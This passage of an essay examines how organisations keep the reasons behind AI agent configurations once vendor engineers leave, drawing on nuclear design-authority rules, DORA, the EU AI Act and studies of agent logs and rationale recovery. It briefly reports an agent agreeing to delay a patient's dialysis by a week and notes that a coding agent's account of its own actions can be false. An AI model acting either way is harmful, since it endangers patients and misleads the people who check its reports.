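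### The design authority and the intelligent customer

Customers can choose to do all this, but few rules require it. Nuclear power is an exception, because a plant can run for 40 years or more and outlast several generations of staff. The IAEA's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), usually called INSAG-19, deals with what happens to the designers' knowledge over that time. The designers hand over many documents when a plant opens, but according to INSAG-19 much of their specialised knowledge stays with them, and their companies may later change owners or disappear.

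INSAG-19 therefore recommends that each operator have a design authority, a body within its own organisation that formally approves every change to the design. The knowledge this body needs starts with a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is. The body must have the power to reject changes and must restore the knowledge if the operator loses it. It can make outside companies, usually the original suppliers, responsible for particular systems. Those companies then have a formal duty to maintain their expertise, but the operator stays responsible for the whole plant and needs a strategy in case one of them leaves.

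According to INSAG-19, an aircraft's original designer usually remains its design authority for as long as it flies. This makes sense when many customers use identical aircraft, whereas nuclear plants are often unique combinations of equipment and site. An AI deployment has features of both. Thousands of customers use the same model, so the lab can look after it. But the permissions, thresholds and habits are particular to the hospital, so it needs its own design authority for them, even if that is one nurse and one IT employee.

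Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the design authority to be independent of the people who run the plant, to report to the board, and to be able to recommend stopping operations. Its inspectors check whether the operator has captured the informal knowledge of key individuals and has plans to replace specialists whose job nobody else can do. They also ask what would happen if an outside designer became insolvent or another company bought it. At the hospital, the manager who wants the agent to handle more messages shouldn't decide whether to raise the urgency threshold.

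British operators also have to be "intelligent customers" of their contractors. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as being able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. The operator must know enough to question the contractor's work, even if it couldn't do the detailed analysis itself. By this standard, the hospital's staff would have to be able to ask why an urgency filter missed a patient and tell whether the answer made sense, but they wouldn't have to be able to build the filter.

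ONR allows "embedded contractors" to serve as intelligent customers if they train and work like the operator's own staff. The operator must then ensure that they can't leave without arrangements for continuity. ONR says that the operator should always treat the company that designed the plant as an outside resource, so that company can't serve as an intelligent customer. Engineer A is embedded at the hospital but works for the company that supplies the model. Under a strict reading, A could therefore advise the hospital but not act as its intelligent customer.

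Where the operator depends on a single specialist, ONR also expects a plan for what happens if the contract ends.

None of this guidance measures whether design authorities prevent the loss of knowledge. Twenty years after INSAG-19, the IAEA was still publishing advice for plants that had lost the reasons behind their designs, although some of those gaps date from before 2003. Small organisations will probably find it hardest to keep this knowledge. According to Nuclear Engineering International, developing and keeping full design knowledge is even harder for operators that buy a finished plant from a supplier. Many customers with embedded engineers buy their AI deployments in much the same way.

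Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can also require nuclear plants to have enough capable staff, because this is a condition of the licence they need to operate. The hospital needs no comparable licence for its agent.

### Rules for banks and other users of AI

Financial regulators have focused on whether a company could do without a supplier. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to be able to end a technology contract without disrupting their business or harming the quality of their services (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move their data. According to FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, a later regulation requires a documented exit plan for each relevant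 contract.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers BBVA, where an OpenAI engineer helped redesign credit-risk software. If that software counts as important enough, BBVA needs a plan for running its credit checks without OpenAI. A serious test of the plan might reveal that nobody at the bank knows which outputs to distrust. But the bank could also pass just by showing that another model returns an answer to every credit application. FinTech Global warns that legal teams may finish their part of such plans early and leave operations staff with an unrealistic timetable.

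American banks have guidance on documenting their models, but it doesn't cover the kind of AI that embedded engineers install. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It says that documentation helps a bank continue operating. If a bank has a vendor's model customised, sound practice includes documenting and justifying the adjustments, which is close to recording a reason for each setting. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get things changed.

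However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC, one of the other two regulators, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

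The EU's AI Act is the most direct attempt to ensure customers understand the AI they use. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that explain what the system can and can't do, its foreseeable risks, and how people should oversee it. The customer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would include the nurse who takes over from A.

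These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital agent that decides which messages a nurse sees might count as high-risk, though one that only books appointments probably wouldn't.

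Even then, correct instructions could leave out what A knows. They have to describe the system and its risks, but the Act doesn't specifically require a reason for each local setting. The hospital couldn't learn why A chose 0.35 from an instruction such as "set the urgency threshold to suit your patients".

### What engineers' AI logs contain

Embedded engineers who work with a coding agent may leave behind a record that laser builders and weapons designers never had, because they explain what they want, compare options and correct mistakes in writing. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the software can record every prompt, the model's reasoning and replies, and each use of a tool with its result. The *AgentLogs* dataset (2026) contains such logs from hundreds of thousands of coding sessions on GitHub, covering each session from the developer's request to the outcome.

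If A worked this way, the log might contain the whole history of the urgency threshold, including the messages the filter missed at 0.5. A similar record would have helped NNSA with Fogbank.

People can lose these logs too. Albu and colleagues point out that the reasoning usually stays in the developer's own conversation history, where coworkers can't see it. One participant in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents at once, couldn't remember or find an instruction they had given in another window. Seven participants kept written logs of decisions and outcomes to work around this problem. The hospital's contract would need to specify who keeps A's logs, and somebody would have to protect any patient details in them.

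With Tracybot, a developer can click on a line of code and read the conversation that produced it. The tool includes the earlier planning, because the final instruction may be as short as "go ahead". It can also turn a conversation into a decision record, filling in the problem, the options and the choice but leaving the developer to write the reasons and consequences. The hospital needs those most, so it would still depend on A to find time to write them.

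Tracybot may also throw away useful evidence. When a developer commits a change, Tracybot deletes its snapshots of files outside the commit. This keeps private data from spreading, but the deleted files may include failed experiments, which are often why a setting was chosen. In a survey of 24 people, 21 gave Tracybot's format at least four out of six for representing the developer's intent clearly. They had only seen screenshots, though, and 19 had at most two years' professional experience.

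### Plausible but false reasons

AI can also search a project's records for reasons that nobody has put in one place. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 63 code changes in five open-source projects in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for it and the rejected alternatives were more often in bug reports and discussions. For example, the developers of OkHttp, a networking tool, wrote that they were dropping support for a feature, but readers had to look elsewhere to learn that it could crash on a version of Android.

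The researchers' tool, Argus, found 93.2% of the sentences that expressed a goal, a need or an alternative, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked out did so. If the records contained ten relevant sentences, it would return about 18 sentences in total. Twelve programmers who read its summaries found them useful for understanding the changes.

Much of the discussion in those projects happens in writing, but A may have settled the dialysis rule while talking with a kidney nurse in a corridor. If nobody wrote that conversation down, no tool can find it.

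A model can suggest a reason for a safeguard when none was recorded. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models explain 100 software architecture decisions and compared the explanations with those of human experts. The models produced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts'. The researchers judged most of the others helpful and only 1.59% to 3.24% potentially misleading. These models were from GPT-4's generation or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

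However, a helpful argument for a safeguard can be dangerous if it isn't the real reason for it. A model might explain the dialysis rule as the IT employee did in the judgement test, by saying that the machines have fixed time slots. That is sensible and may be true of this hospital, but A made the rule because the agent had agreed to delay a session by a week. If the hospital buys booking software that prevents clashes, the staff will think they no longer need the rule. Without any explanation, they might at least have asked a kidney nurse. In Chakrabarti's experiment, comments from unrelated tasks had a similar effect.

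Better models won't remove this risk, because the hospital's records may fit several explanations equally well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between replaying a decision with the inputs recorded at the time and asking a model to "invent a retrospective rationale". If A's log includes the test in which the agent delayed the session, the staff can rerun that test with the rule switched off and learn whether the danger still exists, without relying on the model's explanation.

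The hospital could require the AI to quote a passage from the log for every reason it gives and label everything else as a guess. A quotation from the coding agent rather than A would still need checking, since an agent's account of its own actions can be false.

Coding agents can also record their reasons while they work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an agent that organises research records but has no memory of earlier sessions. It can see what the files contain but not why it arranged them that way. The paper proposes that the agent end each session by logging a few lines about its choices and reasons. An agent that helps configure a deployment could do the same with very little effort, so the engineer's lack of time would matter less.

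AI may be more useful for finding safeguards that nobody had recognised. A model could read the hospital's whole configuration and list what might go wrong and what would limit the damage. It wouldn't recover A's reason for the rate limit, which was the phone bill, but it might flag that a higher limit would let one fault reach thousands of patients. None of these studies tested this. The staff would also have to work through a long list of possible dangers, many of them remote, and decide which to take seriously.
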